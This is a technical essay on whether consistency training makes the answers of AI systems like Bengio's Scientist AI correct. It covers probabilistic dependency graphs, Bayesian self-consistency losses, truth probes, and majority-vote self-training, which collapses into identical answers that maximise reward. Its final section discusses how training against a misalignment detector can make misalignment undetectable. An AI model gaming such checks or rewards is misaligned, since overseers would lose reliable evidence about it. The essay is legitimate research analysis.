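The Predictor has to answer questions that no record settles, such as whether a claim is true or what someone intended. For this, the 2026 design adds a second network, the Explainer, which replaces the 2025 world model as the source of hypotheses. Given a query, the Explainer proposes a few latent (unobserved) statements that might help explain it, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. When a record reports that someone claimed something, the Explainer must also propose the claim itself. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that few records will be in factual form, and that this rule makes the model judge whether each claim is true.

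An example shows how training could work. Suppose the dataset records that a diarist wrote "it rained". The Explainer proposes "it rained" as a latent statement, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.3. The Predictor also estimates that the diarist would write this with probability 0.8 if it rained and 0.05 if it didn't. The probability of the diary entry is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

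Since the entry exists, training will push this number up. It can reach 0.5 if the Predictor raises the probability of rain to 0.6, or if the Predictor leaves rain at 0.3 and sets the probability that the diarist writes "it rained" on a dry day to 0.37. Both changes fit the record equally well, but given the entry, rain is 96% likely in the first case and only 48% likely in the second.

Bengio and colleagues expect other evidence to settle such cases. The same statement about rain also has to help explain other people's diaries, translations, rain gauge readings and denials. A Predictor that had attached the wrong meaning to the statement would need a more complicated explanation to cover all this evidence, and the objective should favour the simpler one. Bengio and colleagues call this semantic anchoring and treat it as an unproven premise to test.

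After training, the Predictor can answer directly, or it can use the Explainer and average its answers over several sets of latent statements, which then serve as a rationale. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the component that generates the reasoning need not be trustworthy, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion "must violate the probabilistic consistency constraints" among the probabilities of its statements, and that J penalizes this during training.

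Suppose the guardrail asks whether a software update will cause an outage, and the Predictor's direct answer is 2%. The rationale is that engineers have tested the update. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.9, but puts the risk of an outage at 20% for a tested update and 30% for an untested one. The rationale therefore implies a risk of

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21

This is ten times the direct answer, so a loss that compared the two would be large. Training could remove the conflict by raising the direct answer to 21%, or by lowering the risks for tested and untested updates to 1% and 11%, so that the rationale implies exactly 2%. In the second case, the rationale would support the conclusion by the Predictor's own figures, and the comparison would add no penalty. Bengio and colleagues' "must" therefore holds only if something else, such as records of how often tested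 updates fail, keeps the intermediate probabilities right.

### Inconsistency as a loss

Bengio and colleagues cite their co-author Oliver Richardson's work on probabilistic dependency graphs as a source for the idea that training removes inconsistencies. In such a graph, variables are joined by arrows, and each arrow has a claim about the probability of one variable given another and a number for how confident the modeller is in that claim. Unlike the more familiar Bayesian network, which has only one set of probabilities for each variable, a probabilistic dependency graph can contain several claims about the same variable, even if they contradict each other.

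Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, measures how badly the claims conflict by looking for the best compromise between them. For any joint distribution, we can compute its KL divergence from each claim, multiply this by the confidence in the claim, and add up the results. The inconsistency of the graph is the smallest total that any joint distribution can achieve:

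inconsistency = minimum over all joint distributions of the sum of (confidence × divergence from the claim)

If some joint distribution satisfies every claim, the score is zero, so a coherent set of answers always scores zero.

Conference slides on a related method, by Richardson, Samiei and colleagues, give an example of conflicting claims in which an event has probability 0.2 and its negation 0.7. The second claim implies that the event has probability 0.3. With a confidence of 1 in each claim, the best compromise is about 0.25, and the inconsistency is 0.013. If the negation had probability 0.1, implying 0.9 for the event, the best compromise would be 0.6, and the inconsistency would rise to 0.69. The network in the first section that answered 0.75 for rain given wet grass, when its other answers implied 0.66, has an inconsistency of 0.004.

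The same score also covers fitting a network to data. Suppose a network gives wet grass a probability of 0.41, and we then see that the grass is wet. We are certain of the observation, so the only acceptable compromise gives wet grass a probability of 1. The inconsistency is then −log 0.41, or 0.89, which is the usual penalty for a probabilistic prediction, the negative log likelihood. Richardson proves that several other standard losses are special cases:

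- Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the inconsistency between a predictor and a labelled dataset in which the modeller has absolute confidence, apart from a constant that depends only on the data.
- Mean squared error is the inconsistency between predictions and labels when both have normally distributed noise.
- The usual loss for variational autoencoders, which learn compressed descriptions of data, is the inconsistency between a data sample and the parts of the model that compress and reconstruct it.

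The "removal of inconsistencies" can therefore mean fitting observations, making a network agree with itself, or both. The two differ in what training can change. In the wet grass example, the observation is fixed, so the network can reduce the loss only by raising its probability above 0.41. If a network produced both numbers in the conflict between 0.2 and 0.7, it could reach zero loss by changing either one. Answering 0.95 for the event and 0.05 for its negation would be just as consistent.

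Richardson also proves that adding a claim, or raising the confidence in one, never lowers the inconsistency. So if we check only some of the claims, we may miss conflicts, but we won't find any that aren't there.

### Choosing which conflict to resolve

Computing the inconsistency of a large graph is usually intractable. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, propose working on a small part of the graph at a time. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

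1. It selects the claims to consider. Each claim gets an attention weight, and a weight of zero leaves it out.
2. It selects the parameters to change. Each gets a control weight, and a weight of zero keeps it fixed.
3. It computes the inconsistency of the selected claims and changes the selected parameters in the direction that reduces it.

Samiei and colleagues illustrate the choice of parameters with a classifier. Suppose an image has the label "cat", but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.1. The inconsistency is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and there are three ways to remove it. Changing the network is ordinary training. Changing the label to match the network's output is inference. Changing the image until the network classifies it as a cat produces an adversarial example, an input altered to get a chosen answer. All three reduce the loss, so we can't tell from a lower loss whether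 the network has learned anything about cats. In the Scientist AI, the stop-gradient acts like a control weight of zero, because it prevents the loss on future predictions from changing the explanations of the past.

The choice of claims matters too. Samiei and colleagues warn that resolving one conflict can create others that go unnoticed. In the rain network, the answer of 0.75 for rain given wet grass violates the product rule. If training enforces only this rule, it can remove the conflict by lowering the probability of wet grass from 0.41 to 0.36, because 0.36 × 0.75 and 0.3 × 0.9 both equal 0.27. But the law of total probability still requires 0.41 for wet grass, so the network now violates a rule it used to satisfy, and the wrong answer of 0.75 remains.

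Many familiar algorithms are special cases of this method, each with its own rule for choosing claims and parameters. They include belief propagation, which passes probabilities between neighbouring variables, and GFlowNet training. For GFlowNets, the method gives a slightly different version of the trajectory balance loss. Richardson and colleagues note in their slides that scaling the attention by the length of the path recovers the original loss, so the new version puts relatively less weight on long paths. Samiei and colleagues found that the new version improved convergence. They also ran the algorithm on artificially generated graphs of discrete variables and compared it with optimizing the whole graph at once. These experiments test the general method and one GFlowNet loss, not an Explainer or a Predictor that answers questions in ordinary language.

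### What each answer has to agree with

Neither Scientist AI paper lists its loss terms, but their descriptions imply the comparisons below. The middle column shows the target the output must match, and the last column shows whether training could reduce the loss by changing the target instead of the output.

| Output | What it has to match | Could training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a recorded observation | The record | No |
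| Weight of a theory | Its prior, based on its length | No |
| Weight of a theory | The likelihood of the data | Partly, where the inference machine estimates it |
| Answer to a synthetic question | An example from the world model | Not directly, but the world model is also learned |
| Prediction about the future | The network's explanations of the past | Not through this term, because of the stop-gradient |
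| Direct answer | The answer implied by the Explainer's statements | Yes |
| Answer about a statement | Answers about its negation, paraphrases and consequences | Yes |

Only the records and the prior are fully external anchors. They can influence answers in the other rows because the same network produces all the answers and the same statements recur in many explanations. For example, a rain gauge reading can change the Predictor's estimate of how reliable a diarist is, and so the probabilities it gives the diarist's other claims. But no record directly shows what someone intended, and when the guardrail estimates whether an action will cause harm, the outcome has not happened yet. So the data can correct the answers that matter most for safety only through other answers.

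The formal language in the 2026 paper has a symbol for "not", so a computer can construct the negation of any statement, but it has no symbol for "means the same as". Before a loss can compare the answers to paraphrases such as "it rained" and "rain fell", a person or another system has to supply the judgement that they are equivalent. That judgement would only require the two answers to be equal, and wouldn't help decide whether both should be 0.3 or 0.9.

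### Where the proposed tests overlap with training

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing paraphrase, contradiction and entailment (where one statement follows from another) with pairs of questions that differ in one respect. They would also test whether answers stay the same under translation, compare the Predictor's answers about a claim with its answers about someone having made the claim, and inspect samples from the Explainer.

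They expect training to enforce most of these relations already. Their argument that the Predictor will understand ordinary language relies on semantic anchoring, which means that the probability of a factual statement must be consistent with the probabilities of its paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions. In a safety appendix, they go further and describe paraphrase, entailment and contradiction as constraints "that the objective penalizes".

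J could contain explicit terms for these relations, such as a penalty whenever two paraphrases get different answers. A paraphrase test would then measure the same thing as the loss, though perhaps on new sentences. Alternatively, J could contain no such terms, and the Predictor could learn the relations because satisfying them explains the data more simply. The test would then check a by-product of training. The appendix suggests explicit penalties, while the discussion of semantic anchoring fits the second approach better. Because the loss isn't finished, we can't tell which tests would repeat a training term.

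Even the second approach penalizes violations of the laws of probability. The posterior obeys those laws, so any Predictor that violates them differs from the posterior, and J must be positive for it. But the requirement sets no minimum for this penalty, which could be close to zero if the violation affects only queries that have little weight in J.

One proposed test would ask factual questions about kinds of statement that appear in the dataset mostly as claims people have made. This would show whether the Predictor can apply what it has learned in a new area, but the relations the Predictor has to respect there are the same as in training.

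Bengio suggested a different kind of check in his 2025 talk. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the latent statements would drift during training, and proposed comparing it with an ordinary language model's interpretation. The Predictor's training cannot change that interpretation, so the comparison could reveal that the Predictor has misinterpreted a statement. It could not show whether the statement is true, because ordinary language models learn largely by imitating what people write. Bengio and colleagues do not propose keeping any of the paraphrase, entailment or contradiction relations out of training to use only as tests.

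## Does training for consistency also make the answers correct?

In several of the Scientist AI's comparisons, training could remove a conflict by changing either side, so a lower loss need not mean better answers. Researchers have trained other networks with consistency losses and checked the results against known correct answers. Some of these losses included quantities that the network could not change, while others relied almost entirely on the network's agreement with itself.

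### A loss based on Bayes' rule

Many scientists have a simulator that produces data from given parameters, but need to infer the parameters from data. In amortized Bayesian inference, a trained network does this in one pass. The usual training method draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and trains the network to give the true parameters a high posterior probability. This can take many simulations, and the network may be badly wrong about data unlike its training data.

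Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, added a second loss to this training. If θ is the parameter and x the data, we can rearrange Bayes' rule as

p(x) = p(θ) × p(x given θ) / p(θ given x)

The left side doesn't depend on θ, so the right side must give the same number for every value of θ. If we replace the correct posterior with the network's posterior, q, any variation in that number shows that the network has made an error. We don't need to know p(x) itself, which is usually too hard to compute. The loss is the variance of the logarithm:

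loss = variance over θ of [log p(θ) + log p(x given θ) − log q(θ given x)]

For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and a warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if it is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. If the light is on, the correct posterior is 0.8 for faulty and 0.2 for sound. If the network outputs this posterior, prior times likelihood divided by posterior is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.5 for faulty and 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.5 for sound, so the loss is zero. If the network outputs 0.6 and 0.4, the results are 0.67 and 0.25. Their logarithms are −0.41 and −1.39, each 0.49 from the mean, so with equal weight on both values the loss is about 0.24.

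*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) proves that only the correct posterior minimizes the loss, under three conditions. The likelihood must be known, the network's posterior q must be a proper distribution that sums to 1, and the loss must reach its minimum only when the ratio of prior times likelihood to q is constant over every parameter value the posterior allows. If that ratio is a constant A, then q equals prior times likelihood divided by A. Since q sums to 1, A must be the total of prior times likelihood, which is p(x), so q is the posterior. Prior times likelihood plays the same role as the reward in a GFlowNet.

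The third condition can fail in practice for the same reason as with the GFlowNet that always started with 0. Both groups sample parameter values from the network's own current posterior, so the measured loss can be zero even if the network has wrongly ruled some values out.

The guarantee is also relative to the scientist's model. The fixed likelihood gives the network a single target, but that target can be wrong. If the warning light actually comes on with probability 0.6 in faulty machines and 0.4 in sound ones, a network trained on assumed values of 0.8 and 0.2 will still converge on a probability of 0.8 that a machine with its light on is faulty.

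### Results with a known likelihood

Schmitt and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing samples from the network's posterior with samples from a reference posterior produced by a slower method. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. One task was to locate a hidden source from noisy signal readings. With 1,024 simulations, the discrepancy was 0.39 with ordinary training and 0.27 to 0.32 with the self-consistency loss added, depending on how many parameter values were used in each variance estimate. In another task, with a mixture of two normal distributions, the loss improved accuracy at every training size from 256 to 4,096 simulations. All the networks were well calibrated, including the less accurate ones, so calibration tests would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

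The consistency loss doesn't require the true parameters, so a network can also train on real observations whose parameters are unknown. Mishra and colleagues tested this on a ten-dimensional normal distribution. They trained a network on 1,024 simulations centred on 0 and applied the consistency loss to 32 unlabeled observations centred on 3. The network failed on observations centred on 2 or more without the loss, but with it the posterior was almost perfect, even several standard deviations beyond all the training data. Four unlabeled observations were enough for a clear improvement, but they had to differ from the simulated data.

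The next test used changes in air passenger traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, with a slow but reliable sampling program as the reference. For the coefficient linking one year's change to the next, the average distance from the reference was 0.161 with ordinary training, 0.054 when the consistency loss used data from eight of the countries, and 0.009 when it used all 15. For the size of the random noise, the distances were 0.304, 0.170 and 0.011. The network improved when the loss covered eight countries, but came close to the reference only when it covered all 15.

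Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a seven-parameter model of a neuron. On 1,000 simulated recordings outside the normal training range, the consistency loss reduced the network's prediction error in almost every case.

The correct posterior minimizes the consistency loss, but neither group trains on this loss alone. Early in training, the network's posterior can be so far off that the loss takes extreme values and the gradients explode. Mishra and colleagues found that training then diverged or made little progress, so they kept the ordinary loss on simulated parameters, which stabilizes early training. In harder problems, they left out the consistency loss at first and then gradually increased its weight.

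### When the network also learns the likelihood

If the likelihood of the warning light is unknown, a network has to learn it together with the posterior. Suppose the network sets both the likelihoods and the posterior to 0.6 for faulty and 0.4 for sound. The ratio is then 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.5 for faulty and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.5 for sound, so the loss is zero even though both the likelihood and the posterior are wrong. Mishra and colleagues point out that a network can also reach zero loss by ignoring the data. It only has to make the data equally likely under every parameter value and repeat the prior as its posterior.

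Even so, the loss often helped in experiments with a learned likelihood. In a standard test where the correct posterior consists of two crescents, Schmitt and colleagues needed 512 simulations to match the posterior accuracy that ordinary training reached with 4,096. On a model with 160-dimensional data, the discrepancy fell from 0.88 to 0.54. When they gave one network a likelihood component too simple for its task, the network's posterior did not become substantially worse.

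These networks still had outside information about the correct answers, because every simulation came with its true parameters. The ordinary loss used these pairs of parameters and simulated data to train both the likelihood and the posterior, and the consistency loss only had to narrow down the combinations that fitted them. But the pairs constrained the networks less than a known likelihood would. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the known likelihood with a learned one in the normal-distribution test, the consistency loss still helped, but the errors were larger, especially in the width of the posterior.

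In the two-crescent test, Schmitt and colleagues also reported how much the estimate of log p(x) varied for a single set of data, but this is weaker evidence than their other measures. With 4,096 simulations, the consistency loss narrowed the range of estimates from about 10.2 to 1.1. The loss directly penalizes this variation, and the network that gives 0.6 and 0.4 for everything would have a range of zero. The comparison with correct posterior samples is better evidence that the network improved.

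If the Scientist AI's inference machine estimated likelihoods itself, it would resemble these learned-likelihood networks, but it would have no simulator to supply the true answer for each training example.

### Looking for truth through negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for what a language model knows, as opposed to what it writes. They left the model unchanged and trained a small probe, which turns the model's internal activations into a probability that a statement is true. For each question, the probe receives the activations for the answer "yes" and for the answer "no". The method, contrast-consistent search, has this loss:

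loss = (p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For "Are cats mammals?", a probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.2 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no" has the same loss.

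Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Training for consistency also roughly halved the variation in accuracy between wordings of the prompt. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. Training with the consistency loss did not establish which side of the probe meant "true", so they used the correct labels to choose the better of the two possibilities. They also described how, in principle, conjunctions could settle this without labels.

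Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and any yes-or-no answers we choose. The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can represent them.

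To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each movie review. The probes were supposed to learn whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them learned to separate the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, each text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes then predicted her answers about companies, although they classified other topics well.

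The consistency loss may not explain the good results. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using consistency. According to an analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite, it was about 97–98% as effective as training with the consistency loss in Burns and colleagues' experiments. In Farquhar and colleagues' own tests, the two methods agreed more than their accuracies would predict. Both methods found truth when it was the most prominent difference between the "yes" and "no" activations, as it often was, but they could find something else when that was more prominent.

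Farquhar and colleagues expect that more consistency rules would exclude absurd features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of a person the model can simulate. Those beliefs can be false and still obey the laws of probability, as a consistent conspiracy theorist's do.

### Making answers predict each other

Later methods check whether a model's answers to different questions support one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels statements as true or false so that the model can easily predict each label from the others, and removes logical contradictions. One version finds the model's most confident label and changes any labels that conflict with it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on such labels matched models fine-tuned on correct ones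 when the training sets were small.

The correction step helps only if the most confident label is right. Suppose a model labels "A is larger than B" as true with 95% confidence and "B is larger than A" as true with 80% confidence. The method keeps the first label and reverses the second. If B is larger, the model started with one right label and one wrong one, and now has two wrong labels that are consistent with each other.

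Bootstrap consistency maximization pursues the same goal with less compute. The model first answers a set of questions separately. Then, over several rounds, it answers each question again with all the other questions and answers in its prompt. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that this reduced the models' tendency to favour inoffensive answers over accurate ones, with signs of further improvement in later rounds. The study also found that models whose answers predicted each other well tended to rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. However, these votes measure preference rather than accuracy.

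The same study trained models on one measure and tested them on others. Training on forecasting accuracy also made forecasts more consistent, but training on consistency did not make them more accurate. We would expect this if correct answers have to be coherent but coherent answers can still be wrong. Consistency training did improve one other measure, how well models handled confusing conceptual questions. An AI judge scored that improvement, whereas the forecasts were scored against real events.

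Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping and contrast-consistent search on harder datasets. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution out of two to a maths problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest that methods follow a distracting feature more when it is more prominent to the model. In a set of political statements, almost every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

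Two of the unsupervised probes did better than expected, learning to recognize correct maths solutions about as well from only wrong solutions as from a balanced training set. But they did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. On a mixture of maths and political value judgements, the methods were almost as confident about the value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about the maths. Methods that learned from labelled easy questions also struggled in these tests, so the problem isn't limited to consistency methods. However, Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people use them where they have no correct answers to check against.

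### Training on majority votes

Another way to use agreement is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard justification. If each answer is independently correct with a probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of answers grows. With two possible answers and a 60% chance that each response is correct, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. With a 40% chance, it is right only 32% of the time, and collecting more responses lowers its accuracy further.

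Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this vote as a training signal in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their model answered each maths problem 32 times, and reinforcement learning rewarded every answer that matched the majority. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy on new test problems essentially matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, it reached 75% of the final performance achieved with correct answers. Its peak accuracy was about double the original model's on all three sets.

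This is a large improvement for training without labels, and others have found similar gains. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained models on the content of solutions that agreed with each other, instead of only rewarding the final answer. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by up to 12 percentage points. When they trained on a pool of unlabeled problems, the gains carried over to new benchmarks and matched those of methods that use correct answers.

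Majority votes can be useful even when they are often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose all 32 answers to a problem are wrong, three are the same, and the other 29 all differ. The three matching answers are wrongly rewarded, but the other 29 correctly receive nothing, so 91% of the rewards are right. Still, training reinforces only wrong answers on this problem. Any improvement has to come from problems where the majority is right, if what the model learns there carries over to other problems.

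This protection disappears as the model grows more consistent. If all 32 answers become the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more common, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under simplified conditions, training pushes the probability of the model's initially most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. So if a model starts out giving the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, training is likely to remove the right answer.

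Longer training can even make the answer independent of the question. On the hardest set, the accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as its reward rose sharply. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed that its answers agreed with each other. Something similar happened on one of the easier sets when they trained for longer.

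*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a clear case of answers that were consistent but wrong. A model trained on science questions correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. All its attempts received full reward because they agreed on 0. The model could still do the reasoning, but training had taught it to discard the result.

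Collapse doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on a test set of 30 problems, it came to give the same answer each time to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model quickly reached agreement on each problem and then could earn no more reward, whereas with a steady supply of new problems, it could keep earning more by learning a shortcut that works for all of them.

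They also found several ways to avoid or delay collapse. They could tell when to stop training by checking accuracy on a labelled set of 1% of the problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably. They also tried collecting the majority answers from the original model once and keeping them fixed. This was about as accurate and more stable, because the model could no longer change the answers it had to match. But fixed answers keep the original model's errors. Freezing the source of the reward doesn't always help, either. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment that rewarded a model's confidence in its own answers. The model learned to exploit a frozen scorer sooner than one updated during training.

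Information from outside the model is more useful, even when it is unreliable. The same review describes a method that gave more weight to votes approved by a checking tool. Only 25–39% of the tool's approvals were correct, but the method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the votes the tool rejected made results worse. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. Methods with no outside information could delay collapse, but couldn't correct a majority that was consistently wrong.

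### When agreement improves accuracy

The experiments differ in what training could change:

| Training | Fixed during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency loss, known likelihood | Prior, likelihood and simulated parameters | More accurate, even far from the simulated data |
| Self-consistency loss, learned likelihood | Prior and simulated pairs of parameters and data | Often more accurate, but less so than with a known likelihood |
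| Contrast-consistent search | The language model's activations | More accurate when truth is prominent, otherwise may learn something else |
| Majority vote, answers collected once | The original model's majority answers | Large gains and stable training, but wrong majorities remain |
| Majority vote, updated during training | Only the questions | Large early gains, then often collapse |

Even without an anchor, a consistency loss can improve accuracy by averaging out errors. Suppose the correct probability of wet grass is 0.41, and a network outputs 0.46 for wet and 0.64 for not wet. The second output implies 0.36 for wet. If a negation loss moves both outputs equally, they become 0.41 and 0.59, which are correct. But if the network had output 0.46 and 0.54, the loss would have been zero and training would not have corrected the error.

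More generally, suppose two answers have errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of r between them. Moving both answers to their midpoint multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + r)/2. This halves it if the errors are independent (r = 0) and leaves it unchanged if they are identical (r = 1). Once the two answers agree, the consistency loss can't improve them further. And if one answer was much more accurate than the other, moving to the midpoint makes the better answer worse.

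Independent errors are therefore useful. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained several small networks on data they had generated themselves and filtered by majority vote. Voting worked better on unfamiliar problems when each network had its own training data than when they all shared data. A single inference network's answers all come from the same parameters and training, so we should expect many of their errors to be related.

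Errors in the training data can be related too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies in the data. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 49%, so the model no longer favoured it. Smaller models favoured neither solution in either case, though the correct solution did get slightly more probability than the wrong one when the false rule was constructed differently in one test. The models were trained to predict text rather than to explain why sources make different claims, so the experiment doesn't directly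 test the Scientist AI's design. But it does suggest that a widely shared myth will be harder to remove than scattered mistakes.

An anchor can correct shared errors, but only if it rules out the wrong answers. The network in the earlier example put the probability of rain at 0.9 when the correct figure was 0.3. If we use weather records to fix the probability of wet grass at the correct 0.41, the network can still keep its 0.9 for rain by giving wet grass a probability of 0.4 after rain and 0.5 without it, because 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. If we also fix those two probabilities at their correct values of 0.9 and 0.2, the only probability of rain that satisfies the law of total probability is 0.3.

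## Does a passed coherence test still say anything after such training?

A consistency loss can fall because a network has corrected its answers, or because it has made its errors agree. How well a later coherence test can distinguish these two cases when the network passes depends on how often each kind of network passes, and training changes those rates.

### The same test before and after training

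Here, a distorted network is one that shifts some of its answers toward an outcome in the world. Nobody has measured how often distorted and undistorted networks pass coherence tests, so the figures in this table are illustrative. The last two columns are for the case where the two kinds are equally likely at the start.

| | Undistorted networks that pass | Distorted networks that pass | Bayes factor of a pass | Chance of no distortion after a pass | Chance of no distortion after a failure |
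|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consistency training | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| After consistency training | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 50.5% | 25% |

Before training, most distorted networks fail because the distortion changes some answers but not the related ones. A consistency loss penalizes this mismatch, so after training nearly all of them pass. Undistorted networks also pass more often, because training reduces their ordinary approximation errors, but even if they never failed, the Bayes factor of a pass would be only 1/0.97, or about 1.03. With the figures in the table, it would take 68 independent passes to provide as much evidence as one pass did before training, but repeated tests of a rule that the network has already learned are unlikely to be independent.

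A failed test is still evidence of distortion. It is three times as likely to come from a distorted network as from an undistorted one, and it lowers the chance of no distortion almost as far as it did before training. But only 2% of networks now fail, so the tester will rarely get this evidence.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) makes the same argument about tests for misalignment, meaning aims that an AI's developers did not intend. In MacDermott's example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail it. If developers use the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they add the test to the training loss instead, he expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because training will make detectable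 misalignment undetectable.

He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it really does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

MacDermott's conclusion assumes that the test is easy to get around, because every misaligned model that fails it is only a small change away from one that passes. This is true of some distortions. The network that understated the probability of rain given wet grass could satisfy the product rule either by correcting that answer or by lowering the probability of rain to match. Without an outside anchor, a consistency loss doesn't favour the first change over the second.

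### Goodhart's law

By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimizing for it. MacDermott puts this in terms of probability. Suppose most things with property B also have A, the property we want. If we optimize for B, we may get A no more often than if we had ignored B.

Paleka and colleagues provide an example with coherence as B and accuracy as A. They compared the consistency of various language-model forecasters with their Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. None had been optimized for consistency. Violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Violations of the negation rule tracked the score much less well, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. So a tester could have used the conditional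 rule to learn something about these forecasters' relative accuracy before any of the events happened.

Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. If so, we can infer ability from consistency only if nothing else produces the consistency. They tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates logically related questions, asks a language model for all the probabilities, and replaces them with a consistent set. Repeating the process up to four times made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but didn't reliably improve its forecasts. The program corrected the model's answers without retraining it, so this isn't a direct test of a consistency loss, but it does show that consistency can improve without the ability that usually accompanies it.

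Paleka and colleagues suggest making a trained metric harder to exploit by having an adversary search for checks that the model is likely to fail. This would help against a network that has learned to pass only a few kinds of check, but not against one whose wrong answers all come from a single joint distribution, because that network would pass every check.

### If training removes distortions

The calculation so far assumes that training helps distorted networks to pass and leaves them just as common. But it might also make them rarer. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the final odds depend on two quantities:

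odds after a pass = odds before the test × Bayes factor of a pass

Training can change both the Bayes factor and the share of networks that are undistorted. Suppose a consistency loss reduces the Bayes factor from 4 to 1.02 but raises the share from 50% to 90%. A trained network that passes then has a 90.2% chance of being undistorted, compared with 80% for an untrained network that passes. The training has made the test almost useless, but it has also made the networks more trustworthy. With these Bayes factors, a trained network that passes is more likely to be undistorted than an untrained one that passes whenever training raises the share above about 80%.

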